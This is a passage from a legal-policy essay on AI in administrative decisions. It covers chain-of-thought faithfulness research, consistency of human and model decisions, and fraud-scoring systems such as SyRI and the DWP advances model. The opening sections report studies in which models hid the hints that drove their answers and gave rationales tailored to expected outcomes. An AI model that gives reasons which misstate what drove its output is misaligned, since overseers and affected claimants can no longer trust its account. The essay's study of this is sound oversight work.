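Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran an early experiment of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. They used multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In some versions, they made (A) the correct answer to every sample question. In others, they added a remark that the user believed a particular wrong answer. The models followed the pattern or the suggestion, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers.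 Only one mentioned the bias, and the others argued for the wrong option as if it followed from the question itself.

Those models are now outdated, and later ones write much longer reasoning before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones. Further training on hard problems improved faithfulness at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

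These experiments may exaggerate the problem because a model can copy a hint without thinking about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test later in 2025 with hints that took work to use, such as an answer the model had to calculate. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. A chain of thought is therefore more trustworthy when the model cannot reach the answer without it. Many benefit decisions do not meet this condition, because a model can react to a foreign name or a postcode in a poor area without any calculation.

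Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and whether the second lies south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave reasons for each answer, sometimes changing the facts they cited to support it. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically in 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a better model, with its reasoning switched on.

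The 2026 paper *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models could solve problems while obeying a rule about their wording, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, and 61.9% of the time in its final answer. A decision letter is a final answer, so if an agency tells a model to sound balanced and cite the statute, the letter will probably do both, and its style won't show what drove the recommendation. The chain of thought is better evidence because the model has less control over its wording, although some providers show customers only a summary of it.

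### What this means for the duty to give real grounds

These percentages do not carry over to welfare or visa decisions, because exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from case files. But the experiments do show that a factor's absence from a model's stated reasons is weak evidence that the factor played no part, so an agency cannot prove that nationality was irrelevant by pointing to a draft that never mentions it.

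A model's mention of an improper factor is much stronger evidence, at least once an official adopts the text. In the grants case, McMahon often inferred from a rationale why ChatGPT had answered yes. That inference may be wrong about what happened inside the model. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied the rationales to fit what the officials seemed to want. Turpin's results make this plausible, but nobody tested it. Her conclusion did not depend on either point. Fox testified that he agreed the Colfax documentary was DEI because it focused on "a singular race", and the government was responsible for a criterion he had endorsed.

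An agency that must state its real grounds has two options when a model has recommended the outcome. A caseworker can examine the evidence, reach findings and adopt only the reasons that match them. The recommendation may still have swayed the caseworker, but someone responsible for the decision will hold the stated grounds and be able to defend them. If no caseworker takes a real part, the agency has to test the system to show what its outputs depend on. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in such cases, and the model's own account of its output would probably not be enough.

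### Whether a person must do the reasoning

Pasquale goes further and argues that the law should often require a human to work out the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments. In his view, accountability means explaining how the agency got from the facts to its action. He makes an exception for simple decisions with low stakes. A video of a car passing a red light needs little explanation, and a computer may handle applications for fishing licences if a dissatisfied applicant can reach a person reasonably soon.

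In other cases, he thinks written reasons should reflect real engagement with the case, including some grasp of what a refusal will mean for the person. He draws on Justice Kiefel's statement in *Tickner* that the minister had to "appreciate who is making" the arguments. He thinks a model given a long description of the applicants would only simulate that appreciation. He finds a similar idea in American law, where *State Farm* requires an agency to "articulate" its explanation, which he thinks implies thought. This reading relies heavily on one verb. The Supreme Court was describing what an explanation must contain, and agency heads have always signed text that their staff wrote.

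One objection is that people also compose their reasons after deciding, so if the law accepts theirs, it is hard to see why it should reject a model's for not reflecting how the decision was made. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in 1929 that he decided cases by a hunch and then looked for the law to support it. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as liking earrings that the person they had picked was not wearing.

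Courts also judge mainly the text, as they did in *South Bucks v Porter* and the Chinook cases. On this view, a generated letter that addresses every point is better for the claimant than three careless sentences by an officer. Adam Samaha, a law professor whom Pasquale cites, partly defends rubber-stamping, arguing that it can be a way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost or a reasonable adaptation to too much work.

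These are good objections to any claim that human reasons reliably report a mental process, but there is still value in having the person who decides also work out the reasons. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they have voted one way and find that they cannot justify it, and some then change their vote. A caseworker who struggles to explain why frequent burns are consistent with cooking safely may notice that the finding is wrong. A model can write a smooth paragraph for either result, so a caseworker who relies on it loses this chance to catch the mistake. A person can also answer for the reasons later, whereas asking the model again would only produce more generated text.

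A duty to think is hard to enforce. Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but notes that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that even random audits cost money, and that the courts that might demand them do not control agencies' staffing. Pasquale would address excessive caseloads by appointing more decision-makers or having the legislature spread the power more widely, but this would use up much of the saving that made the model attractive. A more practical rule would require a person to resolve each disputed point and record the answer before a model drafts the letter.

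### Checking a draft before anyone signs it

Citations are the easiest part to check. Software can look up whether a judgment exists, which would have caught all three nonexistent judgments cited in *KMG Wires*. Someone must still read the cited passage, because a real judgment may not support the sentence that cites it. Courts need to make the same checks, since Pasquale quotes a report that staff of two American federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

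An agency can require each finding of fact to link to a page of the file that supports it. The officer in Adé's case would then have had to look for the page on which she described building robot panels, and no such page existed. Links help less with statements that something is missing, such as the claim that KMG's supplier had never replied. To check these, the caseworker needs to go through everything the claimant submitted and mark where the reasons deal with it. This would also reveal any argument that the draft ignores.

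Both checks can show that a draft is accurate without showing that it is faithful. To test faithfulness, the agency can change a fact and run the model again. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim because the claimant has £9,000 in savings and the legal limit is £6,000. The tester changes the savings to £900 in every document that mentions them, and in a separate test changes only the claimant's name.

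| Change | New outcome | New reasons | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings fall to £900 | Award | Savings are within the limit | The stated ground mattered |
| Savings fall to £900 | Refusal | Claimant missed an appointment | Savings may have been a pretext, or there were two grounds |
| Savings fall to £900 | Refusal | Savings exceed the limit | The model did not use the figure in the file |
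| Different name only | Award | No mention of the name | A hidden and probably unlawful factor |

The tester has to run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same file. For the second result in the table, the tester also has to remove the missed appointment and run the file again. If the model still produces a refusal, now on a third ground, it is probably generating reasons to fit a fixed result.

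Katie Matton and colleagues developed a systematic form of this test in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They had one model rewrite questions to change one concept at a time, measured how much each concept affected a second model's answers, and compared these effects with the concepts that the second model's explanations presented as important. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some given for medical questions misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

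Comparing the two groups of veterans in the grants case resembles such a test, but the descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. Fox could have run a proper test in a minute by submitting the same discussion series twice and changing only the words "Chinese American". When lawyers asked whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, he said no.

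This kind of testing cannot cover every fact that might have an improper influence, and it is more practical before a system goes live than in each case. The checks on citations and evidence, however, have to happen in every case. If a draft ruling contains ten findings and a referee spends one minute checking the evidence for each, that takes ten minutes, twice the five Nevada hoped to need for the whole ruling.

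## Consistency between cases, officials and model versions

A referee who checks every finding in a draft ruling can protect the claimant in that case, but the check does not show whether another claimant with the same facts would get the same outcome. That requires comparing decisions, which claimants can rarely do because they see only their own.

### The law on consistency

English law generally treats inconsistency as an aspect of rationality, because equal treatment is not a free-standing principle, according to Goudie (2018) in *Administrative Law Principles*. An authority therefore needs a valid reason to treat like cases differently, but Carter notes in *Public and regulatory* that the authority judges whether it has one, and a court asks only if that judgement was rational. In *Gallaher* (2018), several companies had settled with the competition authority in 2008 after an investigation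 into tobacco price-fixing. Administrative Law Matters' *“Unfairness” in Administrative Law* recounts that the authority assured one of them that its settlement would fall if another company's appeal succeeded. Lord Sumption called this an "oral assurance unwisely given". Appeals did succeed, and the authority repaid that company but refused to repay two others. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the authority had made a mistake with one company and did not have to repeat it for the others.

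People have a stronger claim to consistent treatment when the agency has a policy. In *Mandalia* (2015), a student applying to stay in the UK had to show 28 days of bank statements and sent only 22 days' worth. Internal guidance told caseworkers to ask for the missing statements, but the Home Office refused him without asking. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful because applicants are entitled to have a policy applied to them, even if they have never heard of it, unless there is a good reason to depart from it. An agency could easily breach this rule by using a model fitted to old decisions or prompted with the statute alone, since neither method ensures that the model follows the current guidance, and it would be no defence that the model departed from the guidance in every case.

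American courts focus on changes in an agency's position. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the federal broadcasting regulator had begun to penalise isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court held that an agency must show it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, though it need not prove the new policy is better than the old. The agency must explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or upsets serious reliance on the old one. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a model update as a change of policy. If it did, and the vendor had updated the model without telling the agency, the agency could not show that it knew it was changing position.

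Neither country allows an agency to achieve consistency by ignoring individual cases. Sales quotes an older English ruling that an authority must not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases", and a rigid policy may also fetter discretion. In the United States, the disability tables in *Heckler v. Campbell* replaced only part of the individual hearing.

### How much officials differ

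Human decisions are often far less consistent than these rules suggest. The best-known evidence comes from American asylum cases, which clerks assign to officials at random. Each official should therefore get a similar mix of cases, so large gaps in grant rates between officials in the same office are hard to explain by the merits of the cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. If those two judges had heard the same cases and granted asylum at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%. An applicant's chances also varied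 with the judge's gender and previous career.

These gaps have lasted. In New York, individual judges' denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6% in 2007, according to TRAC, which collects immigration court data. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports grant rates over about six years, ranging from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York and from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco. These figures cover each judge's whole caseload, so part of the difference may come from applicants' nationality and whether they had lawyers. *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (Rehaag, 2025) also found vast disparities between refugee decision-makers in Canada.

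The same judge's decisions can also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Across the country, judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. When judges deny almost every case, their denial rates necessarily differ less, so agreement between decision-makers doesn't prove that they are right.

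The gap between judges is smaller in disability benefits, but still wide. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, estimated that the chance of an award on a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after controlling for claimants' characteristics and other factors. The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, which officials attributed to training and quality checks. In a January 2026 update, GAO noted that the data the Social Security Administration publishes on its judges still do not measure accuracy or consistency.

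Officials can become more consistent without a computer. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran a randomised trial of peer review with food safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. According to Stanford Law School, half the inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting premises with a randomly selected colleague and scoring violations independently. The two disagreed 60% of the time, although they saw identical conditions. Staff discussed the differences each week and wrote guidance on the parts of the health code that caused the most trouble.

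Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had done alone. Peer review increased the number of violations recorded by 17% to 19% and appeared to reduce variation between inspectors. According to *Stanford Lawyer*, the increase came mostly from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. The county has since made peer review standard practice. Ho and Sherman (2017) reviewed the wider evidence in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* and found that continuing methods such as peer review and monitoring worked better than later audits and appeals, though there were few rigorous studies. A welfare agency could run a similar peer review using case files.

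### Equally accurate models that disagree

An agency that replaces its officials' judgement with one scoring model removes the differences between officials, but each outcome then depends on which model it chose. Suppose two models each decide the same 1,000 claims with a yes or no, and each gets 90% right. Each makes 100 mistakes, and the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so they could disagree on as many as 200 claims.

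| How the mistakes overlap | Claims on which the models disagree |
|---|---|
| Both are wrong on the same 100 claims | 0 |
| Mistakes are statistically independent | 180 |
| No claim is wrong in both | 200 |

Two models with the same accuracy can therefore disagree on up to 20% of claims. In general, the maximum is twice the error rate, as long as that rate is no more than half. Researchers call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity. In 2020, Charles Marx and colleagues studied models that predict rearrest from American criminal records, and found one that was 1% less accurate than the best but made the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. A procurement team that compared only accuracy would see almost no difference between the two models.

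Retraining can have the same effect. Refitting a model to a slightly different sample of past cases gives it slightly different weights, which may change the outcome for people near the cut-off. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) cites research showing that this variation can make some individual decisions effectively arbitrary.

A more accurate model version can still change the results of many claims. If a new version raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, the number of mistakes in 1,000 claims falls from 100 to 80. At best, the new version corrects 20 old mistakes and changes nothing else. At worst, it corrects all 100 and makes 80 new ones, so 180 people get a different result. An agency should know how many results would change before it switches, and can find out by running both versions on the same past claims.

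An agency can do this only if it knows that the model has changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on eligibility and insurance rules and repeated the tests six weeks later with the same prompts and test software. Several results did not replicate. One earlier failure had disappeared, and the newer model got all 74 cases in that set right. The improvement would help later applicants, but someone with the same facts would have received a different answer six weeks earlier. The paper also promotes its developers' own rules engine, whose behaviour changes only when someone edits the rules. A contract that fixes the model version would give an agency some of the same stability. Version changes are not inevitable over short periods, and Priest found no sign of drift when retesting two systems on the same texts.

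*Gallaher* suggests how a court might treat two claimants who received different answers from two model versions. Correcting a mistake is a valid reason to treat the later claimant better, but it hardly justifies leaving the earlier refusal in place. An agency that finds the old version wrong should therefore reconsider the claims refused under it. Switching versions would be much harder to justify if the new one merely made different mistakes.

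### Running the same case twice

Language models can also give different answers to the same file. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one with some randomness. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to zero, which should make the model choose the most likely word every time. Small differences may remain because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can vary between servers.

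If a model grants a claim with probability p on each independent run, two runs disagree when the first grants and the second refuses, or the reverse. The probability of this is:

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

When the probability p of granting a claim is 0.8, two claimants with identical files would get different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this variation on 500 questions condensed from American appeals in which the judges disagreed. They asked three models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed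 in how much weight they gave the arguments.

These figures are higher than the chance that two runs conflict, because a question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed. A model that splits 19 to 1 on a question would give conflicting answers in about 9.5% of pairs of runs. The questions were also unusually hard and the models are now old, but newer models still vary. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave conflicting answers to 6 of 90 repeated questions about contracts in one set-up and 9 of 90 in another. The paper also warns that a model can score well on consistency by repeating the same wrong answer.

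An agency could run each case several times and take the majority answer. This works well when the model already leans clearly one way.

| Chance of a grant on one run | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% |

Voting does not make decisions more consistent when a case is evenly balanced. In the last row, it makes refusals more consistent, which is harmful if the claim should have succeeded.

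A better use of repeated runs is to find cases that need human review. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one model, Jev, five times over a set of graded chemistry answers. Jev gives a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. About 3% of verdicts changed at least once, and every change involved an answer whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. If benefit claims followed the same pattern, an agency could expect the claims with changing verdicts to be borderline and send them to a caseworker. But grading chemistry is very different from deciding claims, and a verdict with a high probability may still be wrong.

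### Different words, same facts

An agency needs a model to give stable results when it processes the same file twice, and also when claimants describe similar circumstances in different words. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a model can become more stable across repeats of the same prompt while becoming less stable across rewordings of it.

Priest tested whether rewording American consumers' complaints about financial firms changed AI systems' decisions. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, areas, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, GPT-4o-mini differed on whether to award a payment between two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time,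 GPT-5-mini 6.3% and Jev about 3%. For nearly 23% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded a payment for some of the 36 versions but not others.

The low percentages partly reflect how seldom the systems awarded money, which GPT-4o-mini did in 8.6% of cases. If it had made awards at random at that rate, its decisions on two versions would have differed 2 × 0.086 × 0.914 = 15.7% of the time, so 3.8% is about a quarter of what chance would produce. Facts affected the decisions far more than style did, as they should. The rewriting models occasionally changed a fact, but disagreement hardly fell when Priest left out the versions that independent checks had flagged.

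Average differences between social groups were small, and every gap in payment rates was under half a percentage point. Changes in wording helped some people and hurt others, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages. An audit that looked only at group averages would have missed most of the instability.

One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite every submission in the same plain style before another model assesses it. When Priest tried this, GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status almost disappeared, but two of Jev's gaps reversed direction. Decisions did not become clearly more stable in either system, perhaps because the plain version is just another wording of the complaint. A majority vote across three standard styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements only from 4.1% to 3.6%.

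The quality of the arguments can also change an AI system's decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals that had divided judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups decided who should win. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if skill made no difference. Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time, depending on which model judged.

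Arguments should have some influence, since the right to be heard is worth little if nothing a claimant says can change the decision. Suttle and Lillis point out that a model might seem hard to persuade only because it cannot tell good arguments from bad. But a claimant who writes alone should not do worse than someone with the same facts and a better drafter. Representation may sway human judges too. GAO found that disability claimants with a representative were awarded benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without, although representatives may also choose stronger cases.

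Irrelevant facts affect different models differently. *Judge AI* (2026) varied how sympathetic a defendant was in a simulated appeal. Among the models that could read the full case materials, half were more lenient to the sympathetic defendant. One set-up of Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction. An agency that has identified its current model's biases may therefore face different ones, which it has yet to identify, if it changes supplier.

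Tests on real administrative decisions are rarer. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked language models to decide which people should have priority for scarce homelessness services. The models' choices were inconsistent unless the researchers gave them explicit information about risk, and did not closely match either the official scoring systems or caseworkers' decisions. Part of the mismatch with caseworkers could come from the caseworkers' own inconsistency.

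### What makes two cases similar

All these tests assume that someone knows which differences between cases should matter. Computer scientists call the underlying ideal individual fairness, meaning that similar people should get similar outcomes. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system will give x each possible outcome. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. For a yes-or-no claim, two people's chances of success may differ by no more than d.

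The formula does not specify d, the measure of how similar two cases are, and data cannot settle that choice. A developer might count two Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claimants as similar if they have the same age and diagnosis. But PIP points depend on what a person can do. Someone with arthritis and someone with Parkinson's disease who both need an aid to cook should get the same points for cooking, while two people with arthritis may deserve different scores. A system that satisfied the formula with the developer's measure could therefore break the law by scoring people with the same needs differently or people with different needs the same.

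The law can also make a small difference decisive. A claimant needs eight points to get an award, so d has to treat the difference between seven and eight as large. Lawyers who specify d in this much detail have written most of the decision rule. They cannot specify it completely where the law gives officials discretion, because an applicant may always raise a new fact that makes the case unlike earlier ones.

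Agencies can test a model by changing one fact at a time. A lawyer can list in advance which changes must not affect the outcome, such as worse spelling, and which must, such as proof of a missing payment.

The formula is also weak as a legal standard because it compares probabilities. A system that gave every claimant the same 80% chance of success would satisfy it, yet would treat 32% of pairs of identical claimants differently. Legislatures sometimes choose a lottery openly, as the US Congress did for diversity visas. Without such authority, chance is not a lawful ground for a decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from office after he settled a child custody question by tossing a coin.

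### One mistake for everyone

Even perfect consistency does harm if the rule or model is wrong. When many officials decide independently, another may later accept a claimant whom one wrongly rejected. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a more serious wrong when one system makes them across a whole field, because the people it rejects for no good reason have nowhere else to go. Benefits claimants can usually apply to only one agency, so they depend on its internal review for a second opinion.

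Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims and caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of them. If all 100 people refused ask for a review, and the second caseworker's mistakes are independent of the first's, 90 succeed and 10 are refused again. If a model wrongly refused those 100 people and the agency reviews their claims by running the same model on the same data, all 100 are refused again. Real caseworkers share training and guidance, so a human review would help fewer than 90 people, but it would normally help some.

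Buying a second model may not restore this diversity. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 language models grade essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules left a point open, the human examiners split into a majority and a minority view. Twenty-two of the models followed the majority, and none reproduced the minority view. Three leading models agreed with each other much more than the human examiners did, scoring 0.77 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An agency would see that as a gain in consistency, but a claimant whose case depended on the minority reading would find no model that accepted it, even if a court might.

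Defenders of automation reply that a uniform error is easier to find and fix. A few hundred caseworkers may each misread a rule differently, and an agency would have to retrain them all. With one program, investigators can study a single fault, and one correction protects every later claimant, as it did after *Johnson*. This argument is strong when the fault is stable and the agency is willing to act. Robodebt's fault was stable, but for years the government did not act on the tribunal decisions that exposed it. The argument is also weaker for language models, because if a model's mistakes depend on how each claimant writes, they are widespread but do not form an obvious pattern.

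Courts are not well set up to find such patterns. Sales notes that the Administrative Court in England has no formal process for examining claims that involve the same algorithm together. He suggests pilot cases or group litigation and, where there are signs of a systemic problem, requiring the agency to explain how its system works beyond the case in hand. But he is cautious about letting judges decide whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. The Supreme Court said in 2021 that judges have no clear standard for this and are poorly equipped to assess the statistics.

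The agency is better placed to look for a common cause of the model's mistakes. It can borrow from Ho's trial by giving a random sample of files to caseworkers who decide them without seeing the model's output. If the model gets 10% of claims wrong, a sample of 200 should contain about 20 mistakes, enough to start the search.

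## Scores that choose whom to investigate

A random sample shows an agency how often its decisions are wrong, but it is a slow way to find individual mistakes. If 2% of payments are wrong, a caseworker who opens files at random will check about 49 correct ones for every wrong one. Many agencies therefore use a scoring model to pick the files most likely to contain an error or fraud.

Administrative law places few duties on an agency when a score flags someone for investigation. The flag does not refuse or reduce anything, so the agency usually owes the person no reasons and offers no appeal. American courts normally review only final agency action. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even a formal complaint accusing companies of breaking the law was not final, and that the trouble of answering it was "part of the social burden of living under government". An agency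 opens someone's file much earlier than it would issue such a complaint. English judges can in principle review a decision to investigate, but they seldom interfere with one.

There are good reasons for this. Investigators who had to justify every inquiry in advance would get little done, and some fraudsters, if warned, would destroy evidence. The person investigated can also challenge the agency's final decision. But an investigation can do harm before then. A claimant may have to find years of bank statements, answer questions about who sleeps in their home or wait weeks for money they need for food. If the agency finds nothing wrong, the claimant has no adverse decision to appeal. If it does claim an overpayment, the tribunal will ask whether the sum is right, and will normally have no reason to ask why the agency investigated this claimant.

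People who object to being scored have therefore mostly challenged whole systems, using privacy, data protection and discrimination law.

### From past investigations to a queue

Developers usually train the model on past investigations, in which officials recorded whether they found a wrong payment. The agency then scores current recipients, sets a threshold, and queues everyone above it for caseworkers to check. The threshold often depends on staffing, so an agency that loses half its investigators may raise it and stop checking some people it would have checked a year earlier.

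The data depend on whom officials chose to investigate. Suppose two districts have 10,000 recipients each, and 2% of payments are wrong in both. Officials check 1,000 people in the first district and find 20 wrong payments, but check only 100 in the second and find 2. If the developers treat everyone else as correctly paid, the first district looks ten times as risky. The agency then sends more investigators there, who find more wrong payments, which seem to confirm the score. The developers could avoid this by using only the people who were checked, provided officials chose them at random within each district. If officials followed hunches, the model will partly reproduce those hunches.

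Even with perfect data, most flags can be wrong when what the agency is looking for is rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 recipients receive the wrong amount, and a model flags 70% of them along with 10% of the rest. It would flag 1,400 recipients correctly and 9,800 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment wrong | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Payment correct | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
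| Total | 11,200 | 88,800 | 100,000 |

Only 1,400 of the 11,200 flags, or 12.5%, are true cases. In general, the share of flags that are right is:

rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

Here r is the share of payments that are wrong, s is the share of wrong payments that the model catches, and f is the share of correct payments that it flags. If s stayed the same, f would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4% for half the flags to be right.

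The model is still useful. Caseworkers who checked 11,200 people at random would find only about 224 wrong payments, less than a sixth as many as they would find using the score. That is a good reason to use the score to decide which files to open first, but not to stop payments before anyone has opened them, which would take money from 9,800 people entitled to it.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

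The leading ruling on selection concerns Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a Dutch system that linked records from tax, benefit, municipal and other authorities to find possible fraud. The legislation allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, property, housing and civic integration. Each risk indicator carried points, and less likely events carried more. If a case passed a cut-off and analysts thought it worth investigating, the authorities received a "risk report" on the person.

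In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the legislation breached the right to private life, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify legislation of this kind, and that the list of data categories, though very long, was closed. It also assumed in the government's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time.

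The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, using indicators its inspectors had validated. It would not disclose the model, the indicators or the validation, because people might then adjust their behaviour. Analysts removed false positives by hand, but their method was also secret. The court saw a risk that the model linked fraud with low income or an immigration background, especially since the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges could not tell whether the model did this, so they found that the government had failed to show that its safeguards were adequate.

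Under this reasoning, secrecy counts against the agency. A claimant who had to prove discrimination would have lost, because the government held all the evidence.

The court also considered the argument that flagging someone decides nothing. A risk report could stay on a register for two years, the police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell the person. The judges agreed that the report was not meant to have a legal effect, but found that it had a "similarly significant effect" on private life. They left open whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR. After *SCHUFA*, the argument that a score is an automated decision would be stronger against an agency that suspends payments largely because of it.

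The Hague District Court asked for insight into the model "or at least" for further safeguards to make up for the lack of it, so the ruling does not require agencies to publish every threshold. The court also criticised the lack of an independent review before each project, since the advisory group consisted of bodies with an interest in finding fraud. An independent examiner with full access might have satisfied the court. The government did not appeal.

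### Nationality as a sign of risk

The Dutch tax authority used a separate scoring model for childcare benefit and sent the applications with the highest scores to an official. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no information about why a score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of this factor discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. Nationality was somewhat relevant to eligibility, because a parent who was not Dutch needed lawful residence, but the tax authority could have checked residence directly.

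A check could lead to large repayments because the authority applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a few hundred euros of their own contribution might have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the rules until October 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

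Accounts of the affair often overstate the model's part. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, including more than 200 families who used one childminding agency, because they suspected the agency. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but a checked family could still have lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt.

The British Home Office also used nationality in its visa streaming tool, which rated applications green, amber or red. Officials examined red applications more closely. Sales cites the tool as an example of opaque algorithms in British government. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, argued that the ratings were circular because refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more red ratings and then more refusals.

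The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the charity's case. A judgment would have been useful, because British equality law lets ministers authorise some distinctions by nationality in immigration control. The charity would have had to persuade the court that using the tool went beyond that exception. Its best argument might have been the one about circular data.

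### The UK welfare department's own analyses

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances, which support people until their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that the model assesses requests before the department pays them. Any delay therefore harms a claimant with no other money, even if a caseworker eventually approves the request. The department made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment.

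UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that developers trained the model on past claimants' data and fraud referrals. A referral shows that somebody suspected fraud, which is weaker evidence than proof of fraud. A caseworker reviews each request the model flags. The national auditor noted some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants.

The department's internal analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Both statements can be true, because a statistically significant gap is one that is probably not due to chance, and it can be very small. With two groups of 500,000 people and about 2% of each flagged, a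 gap of just 0.06 percentage points would count as significant. To judge whether a gap is unfair, a reader needs its size, the share of flags in each group that turned out to be wrong, and how long the people wrongly flagged waited.

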